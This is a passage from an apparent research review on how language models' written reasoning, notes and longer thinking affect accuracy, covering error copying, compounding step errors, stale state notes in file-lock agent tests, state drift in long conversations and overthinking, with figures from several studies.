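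Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma 3 models still became less accurate as the error rate in their history rose, even when the history included program-written steps that matched each answer. Sinha and colleagues regard this test as less clean than the others. The models stopped writing out steps when the history omitted the earlier ones, but including those steps meant choosing whether each injected error should come from a wrong look-up or a wrong addition.

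Telling models to recheck the previous total before each update helped the Gemma 3 models in early turns, but the checks took up so much of the context that accuracy collapsed sooner than it did without them. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes during the checks.

Cutting old turns out of the context worked better. Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when it saw only the most recent turns, and it did better the fewer it saw. This method suits a running total because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. However, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from removing mistakes, because a shorter history also reduces the effect of length. Cutting old turns also doesn't remove an error that has been copied forward, because the wrong total is in the latest turn, which has to stay.

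Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in agents, which are models that work through a task over many actions. They used failed runs from three agent benchmarks, which other researchers had already annotated. They judged that about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, 33 percent on WebShop and 48 percent on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, with the agent repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. These estimates are rough because an agent that keeps trying a bad search may be conditioning on its own errors or may simply be unable to find a better one, and it's impossible to tell which from an annotated log.

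### Training a model to recover

Models can learn to recover from a false line if their training includes false lines. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained small transformers similar to GPT-2 to multiply sequences of permutations, drawn from a set of 60 permutations of five objects, and to write the running product after each one. They then inserted false products into these steps. False products before the latest one did almost no harm, because the model used only the latest product and the next permutation. When the latest product was false, accuracy on the next one fell to 1.7 percent.

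Pure copying would produce a score this low. Applying the same permutation to two different products always gives two different results, so a model that correctly updates a false product must give a wrong answer. Some other breakdown could also explain the score, but the model's near-perfect accuracy when only older products were false makes copying the more likely explanation.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a model on written steps in which the latest product was sometimes false. Its accuracy after a false product rose to 89.6 percent. To find out how, they used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a fact from a model's activations. With these they could read the false product until the last layer, where they found the correct next product instead.

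The correct information seems to have come from one position earlier in the text, where the model computes the product in its activations in order to predict it. Those activations remain available even if someone then writes a different product into the text. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the last layer from attending to that position, the probe's accuracy on the correct next product fell from over 90 percent to almost zero. Blocking attention in the same way made little difference in a model that had never trained on false products.

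This kind of recovery suits errors that somebody else inserts. When a model computes a wrong product itself, the activations behind it will usually be wrong too, so the model has no correct version to go back to. An exception would be a mistake that arose only because the software sampled an unlikely token. The experiment therefore shows that training can change the habit of copying, at least in small models, but not that the same training would fix most of the errors that models make on their own.

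### How far one error spreads

In the box task, every line after a mistake is wrong, but other tasks have a looser structure. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors spread when steps draw on several earlier results. In its main summing task, each of 64 steps adds a new number to two of the previous 16 results and keeps the last four digits of the sum.

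The software cleared the model's context after every step and then showed it only the most recent results. Sometimes a result the model needed was missing, which caused a direct error. If a later step used that wrong answer, Mehrotra and colleagues called the resulting error a cascade error (a copied error in this report's terms).

In one run where the model could see only the latest 12 results, the first error came at step 14, the first time a needed result was missing. The model never miscalculated, but by the end it had made 19 direct errors and 26 cascade errors. In a cascade error, the model added the numbers correctly, but at least one of them was already wrong.

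When three models could see only the latest 8 results, their average accuracy was 16 percent. Mehrotra and colleagues calculated that it would have been 36 percent if each missing result had affected only its own step. Accuracy was 77 percent, with the same ratio of needed to visible results, on a task where the model stored numbers and later recalled them, so that no answer depended on another. It was also 77 percent on a task that asked for the larger of two earlier results instead of their sum, where a missing number often didn't affect the answer because it was not the larger one.

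The models in the study included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6, so copying is not limited to small or old models. But the models made their first errors because the researchers had withheld information. The experiment shows how far an error spreads, but it doesn't measure how often such models write a wrong state when they have all the information they need.

*Can You Follow Me?* (Yang and Ettinger, 2023) had earlier tried to separate old errors from new ones in ChatGPT. After a series of moves, the model had to say which of ten boxes were open and which of ten keys someone had taken. Each move changed two of these 20 facts. With two worked examples, the model got 92 percent of individual facts right, but it got all 20 right in only 22 percent of cases. As the number of moves grew, it more often repeated an error from the previous step and more often changed a correct fact that no move had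 affected.

The model may have repeated errors by making the same misreading twice rather than by copying them from text, because the prompt gave the correct facts for the first few moves and then listed further moves without them. When Yang and Ettinger replaced the early moves with the correct state they led to, the share of fully correct answers rose from 22 to 46 percent.

### The arithmetic of compounding

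The accuracy of each step limits the accuracy of a long chain. Suppose a task has *k* steps and the model performs each one correctly with probability *p*. If success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at another, and the model never repairs a mistake, it gets all *k* steps right with probability *pᵏ*.

The same formula gives the length of task that a model can complete at a chosen success rate *s*. Sinha and colleagues call this the horizon, *H*. Setting *pᴴ* = *s* and taking logarithms gives

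*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*),

rounded up to a whole number of steps.

| Step accuracy | Success over 4 steps | Success over 24 steps | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 8% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 81% | 29% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 96% | 79% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% | 693 steps |

When the per-step accuracy *p* is high, the 50 percent horizon is close to 0.69 / (1 − *p*), so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 693, though it would look like a minor gain on a test of single steps.

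### When does writing beat a direct answer?

Let *d* be the model's accuracy when it answers the whole problem directly. Writing out the steps does better when *pᵏ* is greater than *d*, which means that

*p* > *d*^(1/*k*).

With a single step, this says only that the written state must be more accurate than the direct answer. That is the main term in the rule for image descriptions. With more steps, the required accuracy per step rises quickly:

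| Direct accuracy | Step accuracy needed for 4 steps | For 24 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (guessing in the box task) | 45% | 87.6% |
| 50% | 84% | 97.2% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 99.6% |

If a model could only guess when answering directly, writing out steps improves its accuracy even if it makes mistakes fairly often. But a model that answers directly with 90 percent accuracy drops to 79 percent if it writes 24 steps at 99 percent accuracy each. Such a model must be able to reach the answer without going through all 24 steps, because otherwise its direct accuracy would have fallen with length too. This fits the finding that written reasoning reduces accuracy mostly on tasks with few dependent steps.

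Even when each step depends on earlier ones, models can write long chains with very few errors. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, fell below that accuracy with four numbers, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could add more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5 had added the numbers one at a time and never corrected itself, each step would have needed to be about 99.99 percent accurate. It may instead have taken less accurate steps and done some checking.

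### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that step accuracy is constant, but Sinha and colleagues found that it is not. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn of the running sum, but it failed in half its runs by turn 15, which means its accuracy averaged no more than about 95.5 percent per turn. The formula therefore greatly overestimates accuracy on long tasks when it uses accuracy measured on the first step.

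The chance of making no mistakes in *k* steps falls short of *pᵏ* because of the effect of length, along with any steps that are harder than the first. Self-conditioning does not contribute to this shortfall, because before its first mistake a model has no mistakes of its own to condition on. Self-conditioning matters when later steps still count after an error, for example when a score gives partial credit or an agent goes on to a new part of the job in the same context.

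Steps are not independent across problems either. Suppose a model's step accuracy is 100 percent on half the problems and 98 percent on the other half, for an average of 99 percent. It will complete 24 steps without an error on 81 percent of all problems, slightly more than the 79 percent that the formula gives. Errors that cluster in a few hard problems lower the overall success rate less than errors spread evenly.

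The assumption of no repair fits Xin's models well and other cases badly. A wrong number can drop out when a later step takes a maximum, and an instruction that sets a lamp to "on" corrects any earlier mistake about that lamp. Models can also go back and fix their own errors. To see how much this matters, let *e* be the chance that a step makes a correct state wrong, and *r* the chance that it makes a wrong state correct. If *c* is the probability that the state is correct now, then after the next step that probability is

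(1 − *e*)*c* + *r*(1 − *c*).

Without repair, *r* is zero and the probability that the state is correct shrinks towards zero as the task goes on. With any repair, it levels off at *r* / (*r* + *e*). If the error rate is 1 percent and the chance of repair at each step is 10 percent (an invented figure), the state is correct 91 percent of the time after both 24 steps and a thousand. Without repair, it would be correct 79 percent of the time after 24 steps. This calculation assumes that *e* stays the same after a repair. If the old mistakes remain in the context, self-conditioning can raise *e*, and the state will then be correct less often than calculated.

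## Can a correct note cause errors after the state changes?

A note can be correct when the model writes it but out of date by the time the model uses it. Suppose an agent checks a file and writes "beta.log is unlocked". Two turns later, a different program locks the file. The stale note is still in the context, and an agent that relies on it will try to move a locked file. The model made no mistake when it wrote the note, so checking each line at the time of writing would not catch the problem.

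A note can go stale within a single chain of thought. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) lists "state staleness" among the ways reasoning models fail. In one example, a model keeps a table of partial results and reuses an entry that it should have updated. The more detailed measurements come from agents, whose earlier text stays in the context while their environment changes.

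### Files whose locks change

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a small file system with three log files and a report. Each file is locked or unlocked, and the first message lists all four lock states. An agent has eight turns, one command each, to move every unlocked log file to an archive. It must never touch a locked file, and the report must be locked at the end.

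After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file. The agent learns which file changed but not whether that file is now locked. It can use a turn to check, or it can take the last known value and reverse it once for each later toggle. All events and commands stay in the prompt, so a simple program that replays them always works out correctly which files are locked.

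The researchers ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can either reason before each command or give the command directly. They separately varied how much of the agent's earlier text stayed in the prompt: only the commands, the commands and the short replies around them, or everything, including the earlier reasoning. The short replies often contain remarks about the locks, so they serve as the agent's notes.

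A violation is an attempt to move or delete a locked file. The table gives violations as a share of all attempts to move or delete a file that was still in the log folder.

| Before each command | Earlier text kept | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no reasoning | commands | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| reasoning | commands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
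| reasoning | commands and replies | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| reasoning | everything | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

Reasoning before each command prevented most violations, even when the software deleted that reasoning before the next turn. In eight-turn runs, it lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points. Keeping the old reasoning lowered the rate by only another 0.5 points, which could be chance. In sixteen-turn runs, which had seven toggles, keeping everything lowered the rate by 2.8 points, but keeping only the short replies didn't help.

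Old text made more difference when the agent was not reasoning. In 400 saved situations where Qwen3-8B had to answer directly, keeping all the old text reduced its violations from 21 to 5. For Qwen3.5-9B, they fell from 39 to 5. Some of this improvement came from acting more cautiously. Qwen3.5-9B safely moved only 24 log files when it answered directly with its old reasoning in view, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh without the old text.

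### One toggle after a correct note

To isolate the effect of a stale note, Mouseli and Moayedi collected 150 situations for each model in which the agent's latest note about a log file's lock was correct. The agent had written that the file was unlocked in half of them and locked in the other half. Nothing had changed or checked the lock since.

They ran each situation in two versions. In one, the latest message announced a toggle of that file, which made the remark wrong. The other had no such toggle, so the remark was still right. They tested each version with the agent's notes kept or removed, and with the agent allowed to reason or made to answer directly.

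The table shows how often Qwen3-8B then moved the file, out of 75 situations per column. Moving it was correct in the first and last columns and unsafe in the middle two.

| | Wrote "unlocked", no toggle | Wrote "unlocked", toggle locked it | Wrote "locked", no toggle | Wrote "locked", toggle unlocked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, notes removed | 10 | 10 | 19 | 16 |
| No reasoning, notes kept | 36 | 31 | 3 | 9 |
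| Reasoning, notes removed | 36 | 19 | 2 | 14 |
| Reasoning, notes kept | 52 | 21 | 0 | 19 |

When Qwen3-8B answered directly, stale "unlocked" notes raised its unsafe moves from 10 to 31, while correct "locked" notes cut them from 19 to 3. Without notes, the model rarely moved the file, and it did so equally often whether or not a toggle had just locked it. The lower figure of 10 therefore isn't evidence that it tracked the toggle. With "unlocked" notes, it moved the file much more often, and the toggle still had little effect.

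An outdated "locked" note caused a different problem. The agent moved the newly unlocked file 9 times with the note and 16 times without it. Leaving the file in place broke no rule, but it left more of the job undone.

Whether keeping notes reduces unsafe moves therefore depends on how often the state changes. For files that are locked now, correct notes prevented 16 unsafe moves per 75 situations, and stale notes added 21. At these rates, keeping notes reduces unsafe moves overall if fewer than about 43 percent of the notes are stale. This is a rough estimate because the two counts come from different sets of situations.

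Stale notes did not make Qwen3.5-9B worse than having no notes. When answering directly after a toggle locked the file, it made 20 unsafe moves without notes and 17 with them. The evidence that a stale note can be worse than no note therefore comes from one other model, which is small. In most of these situations, the researchers had added the toggle announcement to a saved message, so its wording was realistic but its timing was not.

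### What fresh reasoning adds

Reasoning made both models respond to the toggle. With notes in view, Qwen3-8B moved the file 52 times when it was still unlocked and 21 times when the toggle had locked it. Qwen3.5-9B's moves fell from 40 to 1, often because it checked the file first.

Qwen3-8B's 21 remaining errors all occurred in histories with an earlier toggle of the same file. In 11 of these errors, the model wrote that the job had toggled the file "again" but still concluded that the file was unlocked. In a new set of runs, labelling each announcement with the command it followed reduced these errors from 26 to 13. The labels had no clear effect when the model answered directly.

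Reasoning did more than update old values. In the ordinary eight-turn runs without reasoning, Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations on log files. In 106 of them, the prompt listed the file as locked and no later toggle had changed that, so the agent broke the rule despite having current information.

An accurate table of the locks reduced violations, but by less than the model's own reasoning did. On 400 saved prompts, Mouseli and Moayedi compared that reasoning with a correct list of every file's lock and location, placed just before the command. With neither, 49 percent of Qwen3-8B's attempts were violations, compared with 32 percent with the table and 6 percent with reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 40, 16 and 4 percent.

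With the table, Qwen3-8B almost stopped checking files and attempted more than twice as many moves, so its total violations rose from 21 to 32. Dots of the same length as the reasoning brought no clear improvement, so length alone doesn't explain the benefit of reasoning.

The reasoning seems to help because it ends in a decision about what to do. The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, then gave the model the reasoning it had written for the other history. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it used the reasoning it had written for the locked version, but it moved the file in 43 when given its reasoning for the unlocked version. When the researchers changed only the explicit statements about the lock and left the plan alone, the model's action changed in one pair.

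Because the agent follows its plan this closely, fresh reasoning protects against stale notes only if it works out the current state correctly.

### Asking the model directly

The same researchers also asked the models whether a file was currently locked. When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning first, its answers were almost perfect if the last value given in the prompt was still current. After an odd number of toggles, that value was wrong, but the model's answers still tended to favour it.

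Mouseli and Moayedi scored this by how often a locked file received a stronger "locked" response than an unlocked one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a lower score means the answers favour the wrong value. Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 on current values and 0.28 on outdated ones. Its own reasoning raised the score on outdated values to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 on outdated values with or without reasoning, so only Qwen3-8B showed a clear preference for the old value.

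The outdated values in this test came from sources such as the opening list of locks and the results of earlier checks. Any written value, whether or not it is in the model's own notes, can mislead the model if it has to combine that value with a later event and fails to. Toggles make this harder because the announcement doesn't include the new value, so the model has to work it out from the old one. Mouseli and Moayedi did not test announcements that include the new value, such as "the file is now locked", which would not require this calculation.

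### Outdated facts in long conversations

Conversations over many sessions can also leave outdated facts in the context. Suppose a user planning a dinner for 40 people works out that five tables are enough, and the guest list later grows to 56. The statement about five tables is now outdated, although nobody has contradicted it.

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines state drift as a model acting on an outdated or incomplete version of a relevant fact that is in its context. The paper first examines a version of LongMemEval, an existing test of conversational memory, that includes all the evidence the model needs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions. Model judges from two families classified 16 of those failures as drift. Human annotators found less drift than the model judges, so 16 is an upper estimate.

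The researchers then built StateMemBench, which has 322 questions about 234 invented conversations on research, shopping and personal finance. Later sessions revise facts, rules and decisions from earlier ones. With the whole conversation in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 14.9 percent of the questions right. On 64 percent, it gave the answer expected from a reader who had not tracked the changes. These figures don't measure how common drift is in everyday use, because they designed the conversations to defeat shortcuts such as trusting the value mentioned most often.

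The researchers also built a memory system that stores facts as separate entries and updates them after each message. Storing the facts alone gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 17.4 percent accuracy. Marking the facts that later messages had replaced raised this to 29.8 percent, and the full system reached 36.3 percent. Removing the full system's instruction to recompute values that depended on a changed fact lowered its accuracy to 30.1 percent.

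Automatically flagging every dependent fact as possibly stale slightly reduced accuracy, which was 37.3 percent without the flags. This was partly because the flags led the model to reject some values that were still valid. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their system resembles the rules they used to create the questions, so its advantage is probably larger on this benchmark than it would be elsewhere.

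A simpler method improved accuracy with six existing memory and retrieval systems. Before answering, the model wrote out the history of each relevant value in order, with turn numbers, and then applied rules such as recomputing derived quantities. This raised accuracy on 60 StateMemBench questions by 32 to 67 percentage points. A control prompt with the same word limit but no histories or rules produced part of the gain, and the remaining 15 to 32 points came from how the model organised the state.

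This method is itself written reasoning, done after all the changes have happened, but Fan and colleagues argue that drift is not a lack of reasoning. When they switched on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reasoning for 50 LongMemEval questions, its accuracy fell from 84 to 76 percent. That drop could easily be due to chance, and the test included questions with other sources of error, so it is weak evidence about whether reasoning can correct stale facts. Still, it gives reason to doubt that switching on reasoning is enough.

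### When conclusions exist only in old reasoning

Deleting old notes prevents a model from following stale ones, but it can also remove useful conclusions. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied this in agents that shorten their context by removing old reasoning while keeping all actions and their results.

The researchers examined 265 points, taken from 31 tasks, at which old reasoning was due for compression. At 52 of these points, the agent had reached a plan or conclusion that existed only in its reasoning. At the others, it had put such conclusions into code, files or another lasting record. The agent later had to work something out again, reason further or change its plan after 67.3 percent of the points in the first group and 36.2 percent of those in the second.

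Wang and colleagues call this "future risk", but it measures extra work, not task failure. Within the same task, the difference was about 20 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 37. The points where an agent has unsaved conclusions may also be harder parts of the task, which would lead to more reasoning even if nobody deleted the old text.

The researchers got more direct evidence by altering saved situations. Clearing an agent's reasoning after it had written its code to disk left the score unchanged at 0.759. When the researchers hid an error message that the agent had already seen, the agent reran the command to recover it. So the agent did not need its old reasoning when the result was still available elsewhere.

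Agents may not need most of their old reasoning. On a fixed set of 80 tasks, deleting all of it raised the average score from 62.7 to 71.8 out of 100 and cut token use by 63 percent. The improvement was mostly in security tasks, and coding scores hardly changed. Similarly, in the file experiment, keeping old reasoning mattered little as long as the agent reasoned again before acting. The result also suggests saving the few conclusions that would take a lot of work to reach again, preferably in a place the agent keeps up to date.

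### A counter rewritten at every step

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested a note that the model rewrites after every event. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a ledger of 400 records. After each record, it wrote a short line that included the number of records so far. In 20 runs on each of two computers, it made no counting errors across all 16,000 steps.

Here each new record is the event, and writing the next number is the update. The model only has to add one to its previous number, which is much easier than keeping the running sums that other models got wrong. Serval contrasts the result with a 2026 study by Pai and Xian, in which the number of the current round was left implicit and became wrong during a long series of tool calls. The contrast fits the idea that explicit state helps, but the tasks differed, so it is not a controlled test of writing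 the number down.

A rewritten note can still be wrong. When Serval increased one of the model's written numbers by 10, the model copied the error in all 20 runs, continuing from the false number and never correcting it. When an exact reminder of the last correct number came before every later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in every run.

Extra text could also disrupt the updates. Over the full 400 steps, putting irrelevant prose and codes before each record caused counting errors in all 20 runs. So did a list of codes the model had already seen, even though it was relevant to another part of the task. With that list, the model's first error was usually failing to increment the old number.

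In another experiment, with 200 steps, the irrelevant text caused errors in 15 of 20 runs. Adding the exact reminder before each message prevented them all, but neutral text of the same length did not. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 8 returned to the correct count for at least five steps, and 4 of those 8 later made errors again.

A note is therefore useful when the agent recomputes it after each event that could change it. The agent can do this as the event happens, as with the counter, or just before acting, as when it works through the toggles again. In Serval's experiments, a program counted the messages and supplied the correct number. Outside them, an agent would need its own reliable source. In the file system, the agent could check the lock, which would take one turn.

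## Does longer reasoning turn right answers into wrong ones?

A model can replace a correct answer with a wrong one even when nothing in the task has changed. In one transcript from *When More Thinking Hurts*, by Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), DeepSeek-R1-32B works on a counting problem from a mathematics competition and has the right answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens. It then double-checks its work, writes that it may have counted some cases twice, and changes the answer to 198.

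Overthinking is reasoning that continues after a model could already have answered correctly. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, in which the model keeps its right answer but uses more tokens than it needs, from harmful overthinking, in which it ends with a wrong answer.

Models often waste text by continuing to reason after they reach the correct answer. *DyCon* (2026) found that the correct answer typically first appeared in the first third to half of the traces of three reasoning models. The remaining text can still be useful, since a model may need it to check the answer.

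Harmful overthinking is harder to measure, because a researcher has to know what the model would have answered if it had stopped earlier.

### Why longer attempts are more often wrong

Long answers are wrong more often than short ones. When Zhou and colleagues let DeepSeek-R1-32B stop by itself on 560 mathematics problems, it got 72 percent right when it wrote fewer than 4,000 tokens and 45 percent when it wrote more than 12,000. They take this as confirmation that overthinking occurs naturally, but the long answers came mostly from the hard problems. Hard problems lead to both more reasoning and more errors, so the same pattern would appear even if continued reasoning never changed an answer.

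Comparing several attempts at the same question removes this problem. *Don't Overthink it* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for several reasoning models. On mathematics benchmarks, the shortest attempt was on average 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more accurate than a random one. Across all the paper's benchmarks, the longest attempt was 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate than a random one.

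Attempts that are already going badly tend to run longer, so these differences, like those in Wang and Reid's raw samples, don't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. A better test keeps the beginning of an attempt fixed and changes only how long it continues.

### Forcing a model to continue

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) extended models' reasoning by blocking the end-of-thinking marker whenever a model was about to produce it and adding the word "Wait". They tested three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems.

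Accuracy rose and then fell as thinking grew longer, for every pairing of a model with a problem set. In one pairing, accuracy went from 82.2 percent with an average of 385 thinking tokens to 87.3 percent with 1,100, then down to 70.3 percent with 15,980. The researchers capped a model's thinking to measure accuracy below its natural length, so part of the rise may come from lifting the cap.

The fall shows that continued reasoning can lower accuracy, since the model only adds to its earlier text. But the model would have stopped after its solution if it had not been given an unexplained "Wait" and made to write thousands more tokens. Forcing it to continue this way may do more harm than letting it continue on its own.

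A drop from peak accuracy can also be too small to matter. Zhou and colleagues used the same method on 60 competition problems, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 28.2 percent at the smallest budget, 55.8 percent at 12,000 tokens and 54.9 percent at 16,000. The final drop of 0.9 points equals about half a problem, and the model was still almost twice as accurate at the largest budget as at the smallest.

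Zhou and colleagues also counted how often answers flipped between right and wrong, but these counts can't be correct as described. For each starting budget, they report all the flips between that budget and 16,000 tokens, so the counts should shrink as the starting budget grows. Instead, right-to-wrong flips grow from 31 to 83. From 12,000 tokens onward, they report 79 right-to-wrong flips and 24 in the other direction. That would be a net loss of 55 answers out of 60, but accuracy fell by less than one point.

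### Cutting a finished trace short

Caldarella and colleagues let models reason normally, then cut each finished trace after every line and made the model answer from what remained. This shows when the model can first answer correctly and whether it still does at the end. They tested five models on questions about images and two on text. The table gives accuracy on two text benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics).

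| Model and benchmark | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopped at the first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

The gap between the last two columns is the share of questions on which a model had the right answer at some point but did not end with it. It ranges from 20 to 33 percent. Full reasoning was still 19 to 33 percentage points more accurate than answering directly.

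No user could obtain the scores in the last column, because finding the first right answer requires the answer key. The method also counts lucky guesses. A model that makes five independent random guesses at a question with four options will be right at least once 76 percent of the time. Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged about 125 lines, which gave it many opportunities to hit the right letter by chance.

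Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should produce more such losses on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones. In the image benchmarks they found fewer, with losses on 11 percent of solved multiple-choice questions and 24 percent of solved free-form ones. This is reasonable evidence that guessing doesn't explain all the losses, although the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty. On AIME, the answer can be any whole number up to 999, so blind guesses rarely succeed, but a model may still name the right number as a candidate before it has good reason to.

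Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut off reasoning traces at several points and sampled 16 answers at each to reduce the role of luck. They tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and programming, with 16 traces per question. On average, 64 percent of the thinking came after a trace reached its peak accuracy, and final accuracy was 9.0 points below that peak.

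The 9-point figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best place to cut each trace after seeing the results. An average trace had about 8,300 tokens and was cut roughly every 256, giving about 32 cuts. If a model's true accuracy were 50 percent at every cut, estimates from 16 answers each would have a standard error of 12.5 points, and the highest of the 32 would be around 75 percent. The trace would then appear to lose 25 points although its true accuracy never changed. This distortion is smallest when a model is nearly always right, which fits the measured losses of only 1.8 points on the easy MATH-500 problems and 17.0 on GPQA.

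The change in accuracy from one cut to the next doesn't depend on choosing a best point. Guan and colleagues found that late steps mostly left accuracy unchanged. In some stretches, the late steps that did change accuracy lowered it more often than they raised it. Harmful overthinking therefore seems to occur, but much less often than wasteful overthinking.

On the image questions, reasoning that continued after an answer had settled corrected more answers than it spoiled. Caldarella and colleagues tested this by ending a trace once its answer had stayed the same for a set number of lines. Stopping after five unchanged lines halved the length but lowered accuracy from 66.5 to 64.3 percent, and stopping after two lowered it to 63.2 percent.

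They also report that early stopping with the five-line rule raised the rate of harmful overthinking from 10.1 to 18.4 percent. This is hard to accept because, by their definition, accuracy plus this rate is the share of traces that contain a right answer anywhere. Cutting traces short can't increase that share, but the sum rises from 76.6 to 82.7 percent.

### When longer reasoning does worse than a direct answer

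Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which they expected long reasoning to fail, to find cases where it is less accurate than a direct answer (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*). In the simplest task, the model might read that you have an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant statements about probability and the question of how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Another version used irrelevant Python code. Each version had 2,500 questions with one to five distractors.

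The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, the prompt specified how much the model should think, and for Claude and the open-weight models one setting was no thinking. In the natural setup, each model answered every question five times with no specified amount of thinking, and they ranked the five attempts by reasoning length.

With the mathematical distractors, all the models were almost perfectly accurate when they reasoned little or not at all. In both setups, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent as its reasoning grew longer. With the Python distractors and controlled budgets, it fell to about 80 percent. Because the researchers could switch off Claude's thinking, this loss is relative to the same model's direct answers.

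On questions with five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent for its shortest attempts to 30 percent for its longest. This drop appeared only in the natural setup, where the model chose how long to reason. An attempt that pursues a distractor will usually run longer than one that ignores it, so ranking attempts by length partly sorts them by whether the model was distracted.

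OpenAI's o3 was more stable with the mathematical distractors, perhaps partly because it wrote less. With the Python distractors, its accuracy started lower but improved with larger budgets. The researchers couldn't switch off its thinking, so its results include no direct answers.

Gema and colleagues also tested models on predicting grades and solving logic puzzles with many linked clues. When models predicted grades, longer reasoning led them to rely on plausible but irrelevant features, though worked examples largely corrected this. On the puzzles, all the models did worse on longer attempts. These results show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, but they don't show that this is common. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the same models stayed accurate when they reasoned for longer.

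*SLMJury* (2026) had small models judge whether students' solutions were correct. On GSM-Plus, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B was right 96.0 percent of the time with a budget of 10 tokens, which forces a direct or nearly direct answer, and 85.5 percent with 8,192. The added errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct working and a wrong final answer, where the model followed the student's steps and accepted the answer. But on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, more reasoning raised another small model's accuracy from 71.4 to 94.6 percent.

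In the other, *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), some questions had no determinate answer, and the model had to recognise this. It did so 77.1 percent of the time when answering directly and 62.1 percent of the time when the prompt asked for the most reasoning. The shortest reasoning already lowered accuracy to 66.5 percent, so most of the loss came from reasoning at all rather than from reasoning for longer. On questions that had an answer, accuracy barely changed.

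### A best length for each problem

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, report that accuracy typically rises to a peak and then falls as a chain of reasoning gains steps. Dividing a problem into more steps makes each step easier but also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. They conclude that the best number of steps is higher for harder tasks and lower for more capable models.

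In a simple version of their theory, the chance of an error at each step is *T*/(*NM*), where *T* is the difficulty of the task, *N* the number of steps and *M* the ability of the model. By itself, this rule always favours more steps. Accuracy falls again only if each step also carries some risk that finer division doesn't remove. With an invented risk of 1 percent per step, the chance of completing the chain without an error is

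[0.99 × (1 − *T*/(*NM*))]ᴺ.

| Difficulty relative to ability (*T*/*M*) | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 75% | 70% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 56% | 55% | 51% | 44% |
| 1 | 25% | 30% | 32% | 30% | 26% |

The best of these lengths is 2 steps for the easiest task, 4 for the middle one and 8 for the hardest. A more capable model has a lower *T*/*M* on the same task, so it needs fewer steps.

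Other experiments support the predicted pattern. In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), reinforcement learning led Qwen2.5-7B to write longer chains on harder problem sets, and larger models within a family settled on shorter ones. But the paper attributes this pattern to a balance between underfitting and overfitting. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) uses a third theory to derive a best length that shrinks as ability grows, and criticizes Wu and colleagues for relying on specific assumptions about how errors grow with difficulty. Because all three theories predict the pattern, observing it doesn't show which one is right.

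Accumulated errors can explain why a long chain never reaches the right answer, but not why a model reaches it and then changes it. Caldarella and colleagues used a language model to classify 4,842 such reversals on the image questions. Most came from misreading the picture or from faulty logic. Calculation errors were not the most common type for any model on any benchmark.

### Does attention weaken over a long trace?

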